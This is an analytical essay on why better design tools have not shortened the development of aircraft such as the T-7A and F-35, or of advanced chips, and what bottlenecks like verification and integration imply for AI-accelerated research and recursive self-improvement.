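# Why better tools sometimes slow complex engineering, and what that implies for AI-accelerated research

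## What does it mean for a better tool to slow a project?

Over the past half century, engineers have moved from drawing boards to software that can draw a part, simulate it and check whether it fits the parts around it. Most individual engineering tasks now take far less time, but some military aircraft, computer chips and large software programs take as long to develop as their predecessors did, or longer.

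Boeing and the Swedish company Saab built the T-7A Red Hawk, the jet in which the US Air Force will train its fighter pilots, as a detailed computer model first. They went from the start of design to the first flight in less than three years, according to the National Academies' *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025). One team designed the front of the fuselage in St. Louis, another designed the back in Sweden, and the first joining of the two took 30 minutes instead of the usual several days. The jet first flew in December 2016. Ten years later it still hasn't entered service, though it could as soon as 2027, as Seck (2026) reported in November in *Too easy to fly?*. Engineers designed its predecessor, the T-38, with drafting tables and slide rules. That aircraft first flew in April 1959 and entered service less than two years later, in March 1961, according to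 The War Zone's *T-7A Delays Compound Pilot Shortage, Expose Digital Engineering Pitfalls*.

An aircraft developed with slide rules took less than two years, while one developed with the best design software available took more than ten. This difference does not show that the software slowed the second project, and it matters which kind of slowing we mean.

### Three claims that sound alike

In the simplest sense, a better tool slows work when a person takes longer to do a task with it than without it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop about automating AI research, mentions a study in which AI assistance slowed some software developers down. Nothing suggests that this happened on the T-7A. Boeing and Saab reported 80% fewer assembly hours and half the usual time for developing and checking software, according to SAE International's *The Prospect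 of Digital Transformation*. The companies were reporting on their own showcase, but their figures would have to be wildly wrong for the work to have slowed down.

A second claim is that the whole project takes longer, for the same product and requirements, even though people finish each task sooner. Mistakes can cause this. J.J. Gertler, an aerospace analyst, warned in The War Zone that digital engineering can also speed designers toward a wrong answer, which they must then undo. If undoing it takes more months than the quick answer saved, the project loses time.

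The remaining claim is that better tools make a more complicated aircraft feasible, so the customer orders it, and it takes as long as the simple one did, or longer. David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the Pentagon, gives roughly this account of American weapons in *Software Development May Drive Future Acquisition Cycle Times*. The most advanced systems became enormously more complex over thirty years, and better tools for designing hardware offset much of the extra work. Meanwhile, engineers moved more functions from hardware to software, where productivity had improved much less, and Tate expects software to determine how long projects take, if it does not already. On this account, nobody works more slowly than before, and an Air Force that ordered the 1961 trainer again would presumably get it sooner than it did the first time.

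A tool slows a project in the strict sense if it makes the product arrive later with scope held fixed, where scope means everything the product is required to do. Only the claims about tasks and projects describe slowdowns in this sense. When ambitions grow, the time saved goes into a more demanding product, even if the customer never deliberately chose to use it that way.

### Cycle time, effort and throughput

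Cycle time is the calendar time from the start of a development program to a working product in use. *Acquisition Cycle Time* (Tate, 2016) measures it from the program's formal start to "initial operational capability", roughly the date when a first unit can use the system. Both the start and end points are open to argument. The Air Force first considered replacing the T-38 in 2003 and awarded the development contract in September 2018. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-7A Red Hawk* gives 2028 for initial operational capability, so the cycle time is about ten years counted from the contract, or about twenty-five counted from 2003. Ending the count at first flight would make the program look much more successful.

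A long cycle time is also different from a missed schedule. Tate measures schedule optimism by subtracting a new program's forecast cycle time from the average for similar programs, then dividing by that average. If similar programs take eight years and the planners promise six, their optimism is (8 − 6) / 8, or 25%. If the program then takes eight years, it will be two years late even though it took no longer than average. The T-7A's planners were also optimistic. Aviation Week reported that they expected to start production within five years of the contract, compared with six for the F-35A fighter, but they started in April 2026, after about seven and a half. Journalists can easily confuse long cycle times with delays. The audit behind Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) found that the average program takes over 12 years to deliver, not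 that it is 12 years late.

Effort is the total labor a project takes, counted in person-months, so ten people working for three months make thirty. It can fall a lot without a similar fall in cycle time. In a hypothetical example, a trainer aircraft goes through three stages in sequence, and a new design tool cuts the labor of designing it by three quarters.

| Stage | People | Months | Effort before (person-months) | Effort with the tool |
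|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 300 | 12 | 3,600 | 900 |
| Build | 50 | 12 | 600 | 600 |
| Test and correct | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Whole project | | 84 | 5,400 | 2,700 |

Total effort drops by half. If the company keeps all 300 designers on the job, they finish in 3 months instead of 12, and the project takes 75 months instead of 84, a saving of about 11%. If the company keeps only 75 designers to save on wages, design still takes 12 months and the aircraft arrives on the same day as before. Design took most of the labor, but the tool didn't speed up testing, which took most of the time.

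Throughput is the number of pieces of work an organization finishes in a given period. In the example, the 300 designers could now complete four aircraft designs a year instead of one. That would quadruple the design office's throughput, but every customer would wait at least 75 months for an aircraft. The company would also have twenty aircraft types in testing at any one time instead of five, and would have to find the pilots, hangars and instruments for them.

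### Integration, verification and coordination

Three kinds of work account for much of the time spent outside design, and the T-7A program has plenty of each.

Integration means making separately built parts work together as one system. The fuselage was a success here because the aircraft's outer surface deviated from the model by at most 0.007 inches, compared with 0.25 inches on earlier prototypes. But the Air Force also wants simulators on the ground that can link up with aircraft in flight, and precise geometry doesn't help with that. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, puts the test of the complete system in July 2027, nearly three years later than planned.

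The T-7A's worst trouble has been its escape system. In tests the ejection seat slowed too sharply when the parachute opened, which could have given pilots concussions and torn off their visors. Verification means checking that a design does what its specification requires, and for an ejection seat engineers do this by firing it from a high-speed rocket sled, studying the results, changing the design and firing it again. Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* (2023) reported that more than 15 months passed between a sled test in late 2021 and the next, and that the Air Force then expected to need at least seven more. The final test, which simulated an ejection at 550 knots, was not reported until November 2026, in Comoglio (2026), *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test*. Redesign after a failed test is a serial step,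 meaning that it cannot begin until an earlier step has finished, however many workers are available. Better software can shorten the redesign, but engineers cannot use it to predict the next firing, at least where the model is weak, and the T-7A's models were weak where the problems occurred. The aircraft flew as predicted except at the steepest angles to the oncoming air, where it was unstable.

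Coordination time is the time spent dividing work, keeping everyone informed and recombining the results. Boeing and Saab used different design programs and needed a third system to combine their models. Specialists from every engineering discipline signed off on every release of the design, which took time early on but let maintenance engineers object while changes were still cheap. The worse problem was between Boeing and its customer, the Air Force. The contract did not oblige Boeing to hand over its full digital models, so Air Force staff could look at them through a viewer but could not use them in their own simulations. The Air Force hired another company, KBR, to build separate models, which repeated work already done and only partly filled the gap. The National Academies committee counted this as a loss of efficiency, which is odd for a program famous for its digital design.

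### The comparison nobody can make

To show that digital tools delayed the T-7A, one would need to compare it with a second T-7A that was designed on paper but had the same requirements, contract and suppliers. Nobody built one, and the T-38 is a poor substitute because so much else changed between the two programs.

A comparison of 1961 with 2026 involves different products and purchasing rules as well as different tools. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, the T-7A has digital instruments and computer-mediated flight controls that imitate those of the newest fighters, and it comes with a ground training system. Blivas and Hunter describe repeated reforms in how the Pentagon buys weapons and study how these reforms relate to the time it takes to field weapons.

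A strong rival explanation for the program's problems is that Boeing underpriced the contract, which has nothing to do with design software. The Air Force had estimated the program at $19.2 billion, and Boeing won it with a fixed-price bid of $9.2 billion. Breaking Defense (2026) traces many of the program's problems to that contract. The aerospace analyst Richard Aboulafia suspected as much in 2023, when he told The War Zone that no amount of digital engineering can make up for a badly underpriced contract. Boeing denies that it under-resourced the work. GAO's listed causes for the latest testing delays include extra engineering analysis, late software, and too few flyable aircraft because of shortages of maintenance staff and spare parts. Some of these causes, such as the parts shortage, also point away from the design tools.

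The tools may even have helped a good deal. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called digital engineering "over-hyped" in 2023. But The War Zone's *Air Force Boss Gives Reality Check On “Over-Hyped” Digital Engineering Revolution* reported that when Kendall looked for data on what it saves, the best available guess was "on the order of 20 percent". If that guess is right and the T-7A takes nine years from contract to service, it would have taken eleven and a quarter without the tools, so an aircraft can arrive years late and take longer to develop than its predecessor even when the tools sped up the work.

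Studying many programs instead of one helps only partly. Budgets, requirements and rules changed for all of them over the same decades. The figures also leave out cancelled programs, which Tate points out would tend to have taken longer than average if completed. Observers of the Pentagon variously blame long programs on too much oversight, excessive ambition and bad management, and we can't tell which explanation is right from start and finish dates alone.

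The T-7A shows only that a project can make very large gains on individual tasks without shortening its cycle time at all, but that is the finding that matters for the question about AI.

### The question about AI

AI now writes much of the code at the companies that develop it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted in May 2026. Some forecasters expect this to accelerate AI progress, because AI is both the product and a tool for making it. Unlike a better aircraft, a better AI may well help design the next one.

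Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. Anthropic uses the term only for the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and says this has not happened yet. An intelligence explosion, a phrase the early computer scientist I. J. Good used in 1964, is recursive self-improvement strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating.

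An explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, not just to speed up once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that automating research may raise the rate of growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. Suppose AI improves in rounds of equal size and the first takes 12 months. If AI tools cut every later round to 6 months, progress doubles in speed and stays at that speed. If instead each round takes a quarter less time than the one before, the rounds last 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, and so on. The sum of that series is 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months, so on paper any number of rounds fits into four years, and progress would explode until something else limited it.

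Now suppose that AI can speed up only 7 of the first 12 months of work. The other 5 go to training runs, tests and fitting everyone's changes together, which do not get faster. The rounds then last 12 months, 10.25, 8.9 and so on, but never less than 5. Progress levels off at 2.4 times its starting speed, no matter how good the AI becomes at everything else.

Experts disagree about which of these cases is closest to the truth. Toner and colleagues report that workshop participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress toward very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. The report's explosion scenario assumes that no persistent bottleneck appears, meaning a step whose capacity sets the pace of the whole process. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden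 takeoff. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, but it names human code review as a possible next bottleneck, since people may be unable to review code as fast as Claude can write it. Code review is a form of verification, as was the work that kept the Red Hawk's ejection seat on the test track until 2026.

A company whose researchers become twice as productive may choose to build a much more ambitious model instead of the same model sooner. Its releases would then come no faster, but each would bring a bigger improvement, so measuring only the time between releases would miss the acceleration. The question is therefore whether integration, verification and coordination will hold down progress per year while AI makes nearly everything else in AI research quick and cheap.

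## Did better design tools make military aircraft slower to develop?

In the popular account, American companies once took about five years to develop a fighter and now take up to twenty. The dates of the best-known aircraft fit that account fairly well.

| Aircraft | Development contract | First flight | Entry into service | Years from contract to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-100 Super Sabre | November 1951 | May 1953 | September 1954 | 2.8 |
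| F-4 Phantom II | July 1955 | May 1958 | December 1960 | 5.4 |
| F-15 Eagle | December 1969 | July 1972 | January 1976 | 6.1 |
| F-117 Nighthawk | November 1978 | June 1981 | October 1983 | 4.9 |
| F-22 Raptor | August 1991 | September 1997 | December 2005 | 14.3 |
| F-35 Lightning II | October 2001 | December 2006 | July 2015 | 13.8 |

Development times come close to twenty years only if they are counted from an early start date. The Air Force began paying for competing demonstrators of the F-22 in October 1986, and the Pentagon did the same for the F-35 in November 1996. Each fighter took about nineteen years from those dates. But the F-15's development time should then include the Air Force's early studies, which began in the mid-1960s and would lengthen it from six years to ten.

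The newer fighters took roughly twice as long to develop, and they were slower both before and after first flight. The F-15 took 2.6 years from contract to first flight and another 3.5 to enter service, while the F-35 took 5.2 years and then another 8.6. If digital design speeds up any stage, it should be the one before first flight, when engineers draw and analyze the parts, but that stage also took twice as long.

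Aircraft also entered service with less verification in the 1950s. George Welch, chief test pilot for the F-100's manufacturer, died flying one in October 1954, about two weeks after it entered Air Force service. The Air Force grounded the fleet the next month, and the company enlarged the tail and lengthened the wings. Engineers today would hope to find such a fault in flight testing, where it would count as a delay. Some of the extra years therefore go to verification that used to happen after delivery, at the pilots' risk.

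### The typical program did not slow down

Six famous fighters are a poor sample. Tate looked at about 100 subprograms, the separately tracked parts of the Pentagon's largest development programs, and found a median cycle time of roughly eight years for systems that entered service from the late 1980s on. Cycle times showed no statistically significant trend, either overall or for aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and space systems taken separately.

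Tate then redrew the chart with each dot sized by what the Pentagon spent on buying the system. Cycle times did rise among the programs with the highest spending. Extreme outliers also became more common, mostly among the most expensive and software-heavy programs. The median doesn't change when only the slowest few programs get slower, so both findings can be true. The slow, expensive programs are the ones that make the news, which Tate suspects is why so many people think the whole acquisition system has slowed down.

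The data begin too late to test any claim about the F-100 or the F-15. They cover the decades when engineers moved from drawings to three-dimensional computer models, and over that period the typical program got neither slower nor faster. Tate explains this by saying that better tools offset the growing complexity, but he admits that this is partly a tautology. The Pentagon cancelled the programs that reached too far beyond the state of the art, so the statistics include only those that engineers knew how to build.

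According to an Army review that Tate cites, only about a quarter of the Army's development money between 1995 and 2009 went to programs that delivered anything to soldiers. Tate would include a cancelled program's expected length in the record if the Pentagon dropped it because it would have been obsolete on arrival. But most of the major programs cancelled since 2000 were technically impossible or unaffordable, and we learn little from those about how long a feasible project takes. The people waiting for the equipment may not care why a program was cancelled. The Army began trying to replace its Kiowa scout helicopter in 1985 and cancelled its latest attempt in 2024.

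Missed schedules are a separate complaint. Tate found that programs with more optimistic schedules later slipped more, and that the percentage slip was larger than the percentage by which the schedule had been too optimistic. Tate suggests that optimism either causes further problems or is a symptom of a deeper one.

Arithmetic may explain part of this, because optimism is measured against the usual time and slip against the forecast. The program forecast at six years that needs the usual eight is 25% optimistic, but it slips by 33%. With a forecast of four years, the optimism is 50% and the slip is 100%. This matters for judging tools because planners who believe in a new design method may promise too short a schedule, and critics will then blame the method for the delay.

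### Does the pattern still hold?

GAO's figures for 2026 look worse than Tate's. The current portfolio has 75 major programs. The 43 already in service took 132 months on average, or eleven years. Another 17 have yet to enter service and are expected to take 149 months. The remaining 15 have no date or a classified one.

The figures of eight, eleven and twelve years are not comparable enough to show a rise. GAO reports averages, which a few very long programs pull upward, while Tate reports a median. A snapshot of programs still in development also overrepresents slow ones. Suppose the Pentagon starts two programs every year, one that takes 5 years and one that takes 15. The programs it starts average 10 years, but at any given moment 5 quick ones and 15 slow ones are in development, and those 20 average 12.5 years.

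The mix of programs counted as major has also changed. The Pentagon now runs many of the programs it hopes to finish within five years on a separate track, the "middle tier of acquisition", and by law these do not count as major programs. GAO reviewed 23 of the largest of these middle-tier programs. Excluding quick programs raises the average development time of the rest, even if nobody works more slowly.

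Other factors suggest that the 149-month average understates development time. It is a forecast, and GAO expects it to rise because six programs have no new delivery date yet and several others are postponing tests required before delivery. The Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle, the Navy's Constellation frigate and the control system for GPS satellites were all terminated or facing termination, after more than seven, five and thirteen years in development, respectively. Like programs cancelled earlier, they will not be counted in an average of finished programs.

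So the more expensive programs in the portfolio are still very slow. These averages cannot show whether the typical program has slowed since Tate's study.

### The F-35

The F-35 is the largest of the expensive programs, and its engineers had the best design tools of their day. Lockheed Martin won the contract in October 2001. It planned to design three versions of the fighter as computer models, share the models with its partners and send them straight to the machines that cut the parts. The Marines expected a usable aircraft in 2010.

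The F-35 program also meant to replace much of its testing with simulation. GAO reported in 2009 that the program planned to verify about 83% of the aircraft's capabilities using laboratories, a flying test bed and desk studies, and only 17% using flight tests of the F-35 itself.

By 2004, before any F-35 had flown, the version that lands vertically was more than 2,000 pounds too heavy because weight estimates made before the detailed design had been too low. Lockheed had to redesign much of the structure to reduce the weight.

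The Pentagon began ordering production F-35s in 2007, within months of the first flight. Development flight testing continued until April 2018, by which time Lockheed had delivered nearly 300 jets. Each fault that test pilots found meant correcting the design, the aircraft on the assembly line and those already in service. GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023) calls this overlap of development, testing and production "concurrency" and warns that it can cause significant rework, meaning work redone because of an error or a change to a connected part.

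In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice." He said the program had wrongly assumed its modeling and simulation were so good that flight testing would find no problems. This is the most direct evidence in this history that a design tool delayed a project. The delay came from managers trusting the simulations enough to start building, not from the simulations taking longer to run than older methods.

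Simulation also delayed the end of the program. The F-35's operational tests had to include dense enemy air defenses that no test range could reproduce, so the Pentagon needed a simulator good enough to replace them in testing. Government engineers did not have it ready for the tests until 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than 22 years after awarding the development contract.

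### One aircraft, many software releases

Almost every function of the F-35 depends on software, as Tate points out, and its developers released that software in blocks. The Marines declared their jets ready in July 2015 with Block 2B, which supported only a few weapons. The Air Force followed in August 2016 with Block 3i, which was largely the same software moved to a newer processor. That move alone caused problems that forced pilots to restart the radar in flight. Block 3F, which had the full combat capability originally planned, finished development testing in 2018.

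Lockheed is now repeating the exercise on a larger scale. Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3, is a $1.9 billion package of new computing hardware and software that was due in April 2023, according to Defense One (2025). Lockheed said in June 2025 that it had completed a combat-capable version, but program officials expected deliveries of combat-capable jets to begin only in 2026, three years late. American forces had received none by the end of September 2025, according to a Pentagon test office report covered by The Aviationist (2026).

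The factory kept building aircraft during this time, but deliveries paused for about a year until July 2024, then resumed with unfinished software. According to Task & Purpose, GAO found that all 110 aircraft delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days compared with 61 the year before. The Marines have since accepted six jets without a new radar because it was behind schedule, according to Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars*.

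GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time an F-35 can perform at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. According to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026), Air Force officials attributed the latest drop partly to software delays that left new jets unable to perform their missions. They also cited corrosion and scarce parts.

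TR-3 exists to run Block 4, a package of new weapons, sensors and other improvements. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) put Block 4 at more than $6 billion over its original cost estimate and at least five years late. In response, the program is reducing Block 4 to only some of its original 66 capabilities, plus others added later, and those that need an engine upgrade will wait until around 2033, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Government Accountability Office warns Lockheed Martin's F-35 Block 4 upgrades face delays*.

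The Small Diameter Bomb II shows how much the aircraft can affect a weapon's schedule. The bomb entered service on the Navy's older F/A-18E/F in January 2026, after more than five years of delays. GAO reports that the same bomb is two years late on the F-35 and may slip by two more, and that program officials blame the fighter's software for the possible further delay. The remaining work is mostly integration.

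### The T-7A

The T-7A is a much simpler aircraft than the F-35, and its digital design was much newer. In 2023 GAO found it nearly ten years behind its first estimate, but most of that delay came before Boeing had a contract, so the total is not a measure of Boeing's methods. The Air Force started the program in 2011 and did not sign the contract until September 2018, after its own decisions about funding and priorities had delayed it. The aircraft was then due to enter service in 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-7 Trainer's IOC Slips Again, This Time to Spring 2027* reported the new date in April 2023, so only about three of the ten years of delay came after the contract. The Air Force has since added roughly another year, according to Defense Daily's *Expected IOC for T-7A Not Until Second Quarter of FY 2028*.

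The two aircraft that Boeing and Saab flew in 2016 were company prototypes. DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)* describes them as "substantially different" from the five development aircraft that the Air Force ordered, and DOT&E will not use their test data in its final evaluation. The first of those five flew in June 2023, nearly five years after the contract. Digital design got a demonstrator into the air very quickly, which helped Boeing win the contract, but it did much less to speed up the aircraft that the Air Force has to certify.

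Part of the trouble with the ejection seat comes from a rule change. Until 2016 the Air Force required that an ejection carry no more than a 5% chance of an incapacitating major injury. That year it applied the same limit to moderate injuries, including concussion. The engineers who put the T-38 into service in 1961 did not have to meet this standard, and better drafting software would not have let Boeing skip the rocket-sled tests that show that a seat meets it. The Air Force had completed 17 of 22 planned test events by the time of the test office's report on fiscal 2025.

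The flight software has been slow in a different way, because flight tests keep adding to the work. In 2023 GAO thought it might need five or six more versions, according to Breaking Defense's *Boeing backs T-7 amid stinging GAO report* (2023). In 2026 Boeing estimated that a usable first version of the aircraft would need four more incremental releases and then one further release. The software progressed between these estimates, which cover different lists of work. A version delivered at the end of 2024 brought full functionality and important fixes. DOT&E warned that most of the test points still to fly could force further changes to the software and flight controls.

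The T-7A also repeats some of the F-35's overlap between development and production. Boeing began making production parts in March 2022, before the Air Force had ordered any production aircraft. The Air Force approved production in April 2026, although most development testing will run until April 2028 and the less urgent parts until May 2029. NTSA, the training and simulation industry's association, reported that the first production jet is due in spring 2027. The Air Force will at least limit its risk by approving each of the first three production lots separately, according to Air University's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C*, so that it can still change its plans in response to test results.

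GAO does not list digital design among the causes and, if anything, wants more of it. The T-7A program uses a digital model but does not plan to use a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the aircraft that is updated with data from the real one, or a "digital thread", which links everyone involved to the same data. GAO argues that both could reduce the risk of building aircraft while still testing them. On this view, the program used digital tools heavily in design and assembly but too little afterward.

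### The B-21 and the F-47

Defenders of digital engineering usually point to newer aircraft, above all the B-21 stealth bomber. Northrop Grumman won the contract in October 2015 and first flew the aircraft in November 2023, eight years later. Its predecessor, the B-2, took slightly less than eight years to go from contract to first flight, between 1981 and 1989. The Air Force has planned to base the first operational B-21s in South Dakota in 2027, about twelve years after the contract. The first B-2 also took about twelve years to reach its base.

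That is disappointing for a showcase, but Northrop built the first B-21 with production tooling, so the aircraft in flight test should be much closer to the ones the Air Force receives than the T-7A prototypes were to their production version. If so, the gain will come after first flight, when the F-22 and F-35 lost most of their time. Outsiders cannot check much of this yet, because large parts of the schedule are classified and GAO's annual report does not assess the program separately.

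The F-47 fighter is at an even earlier stage. Boeing won the contract in March 2025, and that September the Air Force's chief of staff said that it would fly in 2028. Three years from contract to first flight would be about as fast as the F-4. But experimental aircraft had already been flying for about five years when Boeing won, so much of the learning took place before the contract. This is a promising way to run a program, but it also makes the official cycle time look shorter. So far neither aircraft shows that digital tools have shortened the full time from contract to service.

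### Who or what else is to blame?

Demanding requirements are the best-supported explanation for slower development. Tate found that programs with more listed requirements took longer, at least when budgets were growing. He also cites Gene Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, who scored space probes for complexity and found that the scores predicted development time well. Nearly all the partial or complete mission failures were probes that NASA had tried to develop faster than their scores implied.

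The F-117 in the table took less than five years. Tate uses it as an example of a system with extremely limited requirements, where the buyer accepts ordinary performance in most respects to gain one urgently needed ability. More recently, the F-15EX, an updated version of the 1970s fighter, started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years, according to GAO. Its builders had modern tools too, so the tools alone cannot explain why other aircraft take fourteen years.

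Programs that start with an old airframe can run late too. Boeing is also converting two 747s into presidential aircraft under a fixed-price contract that doesn't require digital engineering, and that program is almost three years behind its current schedule. One comparison proves little, but this one is consistent with the T-7A's troubles having more to do with Boeing and its contract than with computer models.

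Unstable funding delayed the T-7A before 2018. For other aircraft, its effect is hard to separate from other causes of delay, because Congress and the Pentagon often cut funding for programs already in trouble.

Many people in the defense industry blame slow development mainly on oversight. The Pentagon's middle-tier track offers a rough test of this explanation, because it was meant to speed programs up through lighter procedures. Some programs did move faster, including the F-15EX. But 18 of the 40 programs that entered between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and GAO found that such programs struggled to get it ready in time. Lighter procedures seem to help when the engineering is nearly done. Still, GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) describes decades of lost time across the Pentagon's most expensive programs, so much of the delay can still be blamed on bad management.

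Having fewer programs probably makes the requirements problem worse. Between 1954 and 1959 the Air Force put six new fighter types into service, from the F-100 to the F-106. An officer whose preferred feature was left out of one aircraft could wait a year or two for the next. The F-35 had to replace several aircraft for three services at once, and an officer whose feature was left out might have waited decades for another chance. This explanation is plausible, but there are too few fighter programs to test it properly.

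I know of no good evidence that better tools made engineers slower at designing aircraft. Misplaced trust in simulation did delay the F-35, but it explains only part of the extra time. The fighter took 7.7 years longer than the F-15, and nearly three of those years were in the plan from the start. The other five or so were overrun, and the weight problem caused some of that, so trust in simulation accounts for the rest at most. The Air Force had made the same kind of mistake without computers in the 1950s, when it had the F-102 fighter put into production before testing was complete. The aircraft turned out to be unable to break the sound barrier, and the manufacturer scrapped about two thirds of the tooling.

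The tools probably have a larger effect on what the Pentagon asks for. Nobody could have ordered a stealth fighter run almost entirely by software in 1969. If the Air Force is satisfied with another F-15, it can apparently still get one in about five years.

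## Why do chips still take years when so much of their design is automated?

In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers drew chips on graph paper, and technicians cut the pattern for each layer out of red film with craft knives. Chip design software, which the industry calls electronic design automation (EDA), now arranges billions of transistors, so chip designers have automated their work much further than aircraft designers have. But *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) still describes a chip project as a relay race lasting several years.

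### From specification to working chip

Wong and colleagues divide the race into thirteen legs, which fit into seven broader steps.

| Step | What happens | What software does | Wait for a factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Architects set the chip's functions, speed, power use and cost | Simulates alternatives; AI increasingly searches among them | No |
| Logic design | Engineers write code describing what the circuit does at each tick of its clock | Flags coding mistakes; AI can draft some of the code | No |
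| Verification | Engineers check that the code does what the specification requires | Generates and runs millions of tests | No |
| Physical layout | The code becomes logic gates with positions and wiring | Chooses the gates, places them and routes the wires | No |
| First silicon | A factory makes the first chips | Controls the machines, but the process still takes 3–4 months | Yes |
| Testing | Engineers run real chips on test boards | Runs tests and records faults | Only for the chips to arrive |
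| Correction | Engineers fix the faults and order a new version | Speeds up the redesign | Yes, again |

In practice the steps overlap. When engineers find a bug in verification, they go back to the code, and when a signal arrives too late in the physical layout, they rework the circuit.

Verification is harder to automate than layout because someone has to decide what counts as correct. In simulation, engineers define which inputs are legal, and software generates millions of them at random and compares the design's output with a reference model's. In formal verification, software proves that a property holds for every input, such as that a certain signal never lasts more than three clock cycles. Neither method will catch a mistake in the specification. Harry Foster, now chief verification scientist at the toolmaker Siemens EDA, has surveyed the industry for years. His *Trends in Functional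 Verification* reports that verification engineers spent 39% of their time debugging in 2016, more than on any other activity.

After engineers send the finished layout to the factory, a step called "tape-out", the factory needs three to four months to put the silicon through thousands of processing steps. Hiring more designers does not shorten that time. When the chips come back, engineers have to test them across a range of voltages and temperatures, raise the share of chips that work, and tune the production tests. The trade site AnySilicon warns that many schedules leave this phase out. If engineers find a fault that they cannot work around in software, they order a corrected version, or "respin". This adds months and requires a new set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuit, which costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced chip.

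But manufacturing accounts for only months of the years a chip takes. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Design* (2001), an industry forecast, put manufacturing times in weeks, with low uncertainty, and design and verification times in months or years, with high uncertainty. Manufacturing now takes three to four months, so even two runs take eight months at most. Most of a long project is therefore spent on design and verification, the steps that software was supposed to speed up.

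### The crisis predicted in the 1990s

The industry once expected these steps to get much slower. William Spencer of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, warned of a "design productivity crisis". Spencer and Seitz (1997), in *Engines of Progress*, reported that the complexity of chips was growing by about 60% a year, while designers' productivity was growing by only about 20%. Over ten years, complexity would grow about 110-fold (1.6¹⁰) and productivity about 6.2-fold (1.2¹⁰), leaving a gap of roughly 18 times. To design chips as complex as the factories could make, a company would need about 18 times as many designers, or the same designers for 18 times as long.

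The shortfall depends heavily on the growth rates. Foster gives the rates in SEMATECH's warning as 40% and 20% a year, which makes the shortfall after ten years less than fivefold.

In either version, the crisis never happened. The average project in Foster's surveys had 7.8 design engineers at its busiest in 2007 and 10.5 in 2016. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, used the 2012 survey to explain why. According to Foster (2021), in *Out of the Verification Crisis*, the main reasons were that design software kept improving and companies began to reuse finished blocks, many of them bought from specialists.

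Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the logic in most large chips is new. The rest consists of older or licensed blocks, such as processor cores from Arm and memory controllers from Synopsys. If a quarter of the logic is new and the rest takes no work to include, reuse accounts for a factor of four in Spencer's gap of 18. Better tools would have to account for the remaining factor of about 4.4.

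Tools and reuse may well have managed that. The 2001 roadmap estimated that the chip for a handheld organizer cost about $15 million to design, and that it would have cost $342 million without the advances since 1993. That is a 23-fold improvement in eight years, or about 48% a year. These figures come from a cost model, not from measured projects. If they are roughly right, the 20% in the original warning was much too low.

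The 60% figure probably overstated the problem too, because engineers can design a block once and repeat it many times across a chip, and each copy adds transistors but little design work.

Wong and colleagues describe a similar gap today, with complexity growing by about 50% a year and productivity by 20%. If a gap of that size had existed since 1997, designing a leading chip would now take more than 600 times as much labor as it did then. Design teams have grown by far less than that, so these growth rates are a poor guide to how long a project will take.

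### Foster's other warning

In the same 2013 talk, Foster warned that tools and reuse would not be enough for verification, where effort was growing at a "double exponential" rate. A likely reason is that doubling the bits of memory in a circuit squares the number of states it can be in, and chipmakers have doubled the number of bits many times. One bit has two possible states, ten bits have 1,024 and twenty have about a million.

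Staffing followed that curve only at first. The average project's peak number of verification engineers rose about 10% a year, from 4.8 in 2007 to 11.6 in 2016. But Semiconductor Engineering's *Beyond The Water Cooler* gives average growth of 6.8% a year from 2007 to 2020, which implies the number hardly changed after 2016. Verification's share of project time rose from 46% in 2007 to 56% in 2012 and then leveled off.

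No team could check every possible state of a chip, so engineers test a selection and stop when they are confident enough or out of time. If verification falls behind, the project doesn't have to take longer, because the team can send the design to the factory with more undetected faults.

Reuse helps less in checking a chip than in designing it, because a company that buys a finished block still has to check that it works with all the others. The F-35 had the same integration problem. Advanced chips already had about 150 blocks in 2016, and Foster noted then that common testing methods worked well on single blocks but less well on whole chips. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that, as a result, a product can fail under real operating conditions even when every block is correct and the software starts up properly on an emulated chip.

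### The 2026 survey

The latest of Foster's surveys, which Siemens runs with the Wilson Research Group, suggests that more faults are indeed reaching the factory. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, 320 of whom worked on custom chips. First-silicon success means that a chip can go into production from its first manufactured version. Only 5% of the custom-chip participants reported it, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens. Verification took 49% of their project time on average, and most projects in the survey were behind schedule.

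The first-silicon success rate was fairly stable for a long time. It was about 30% in 2016, and Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* reports 32% for 2020, followed by a fall to 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024. The share of projects behind schedule changed much less. It was 68% in 2007 and 66% in 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 12*, before rising to 75% in 2024.

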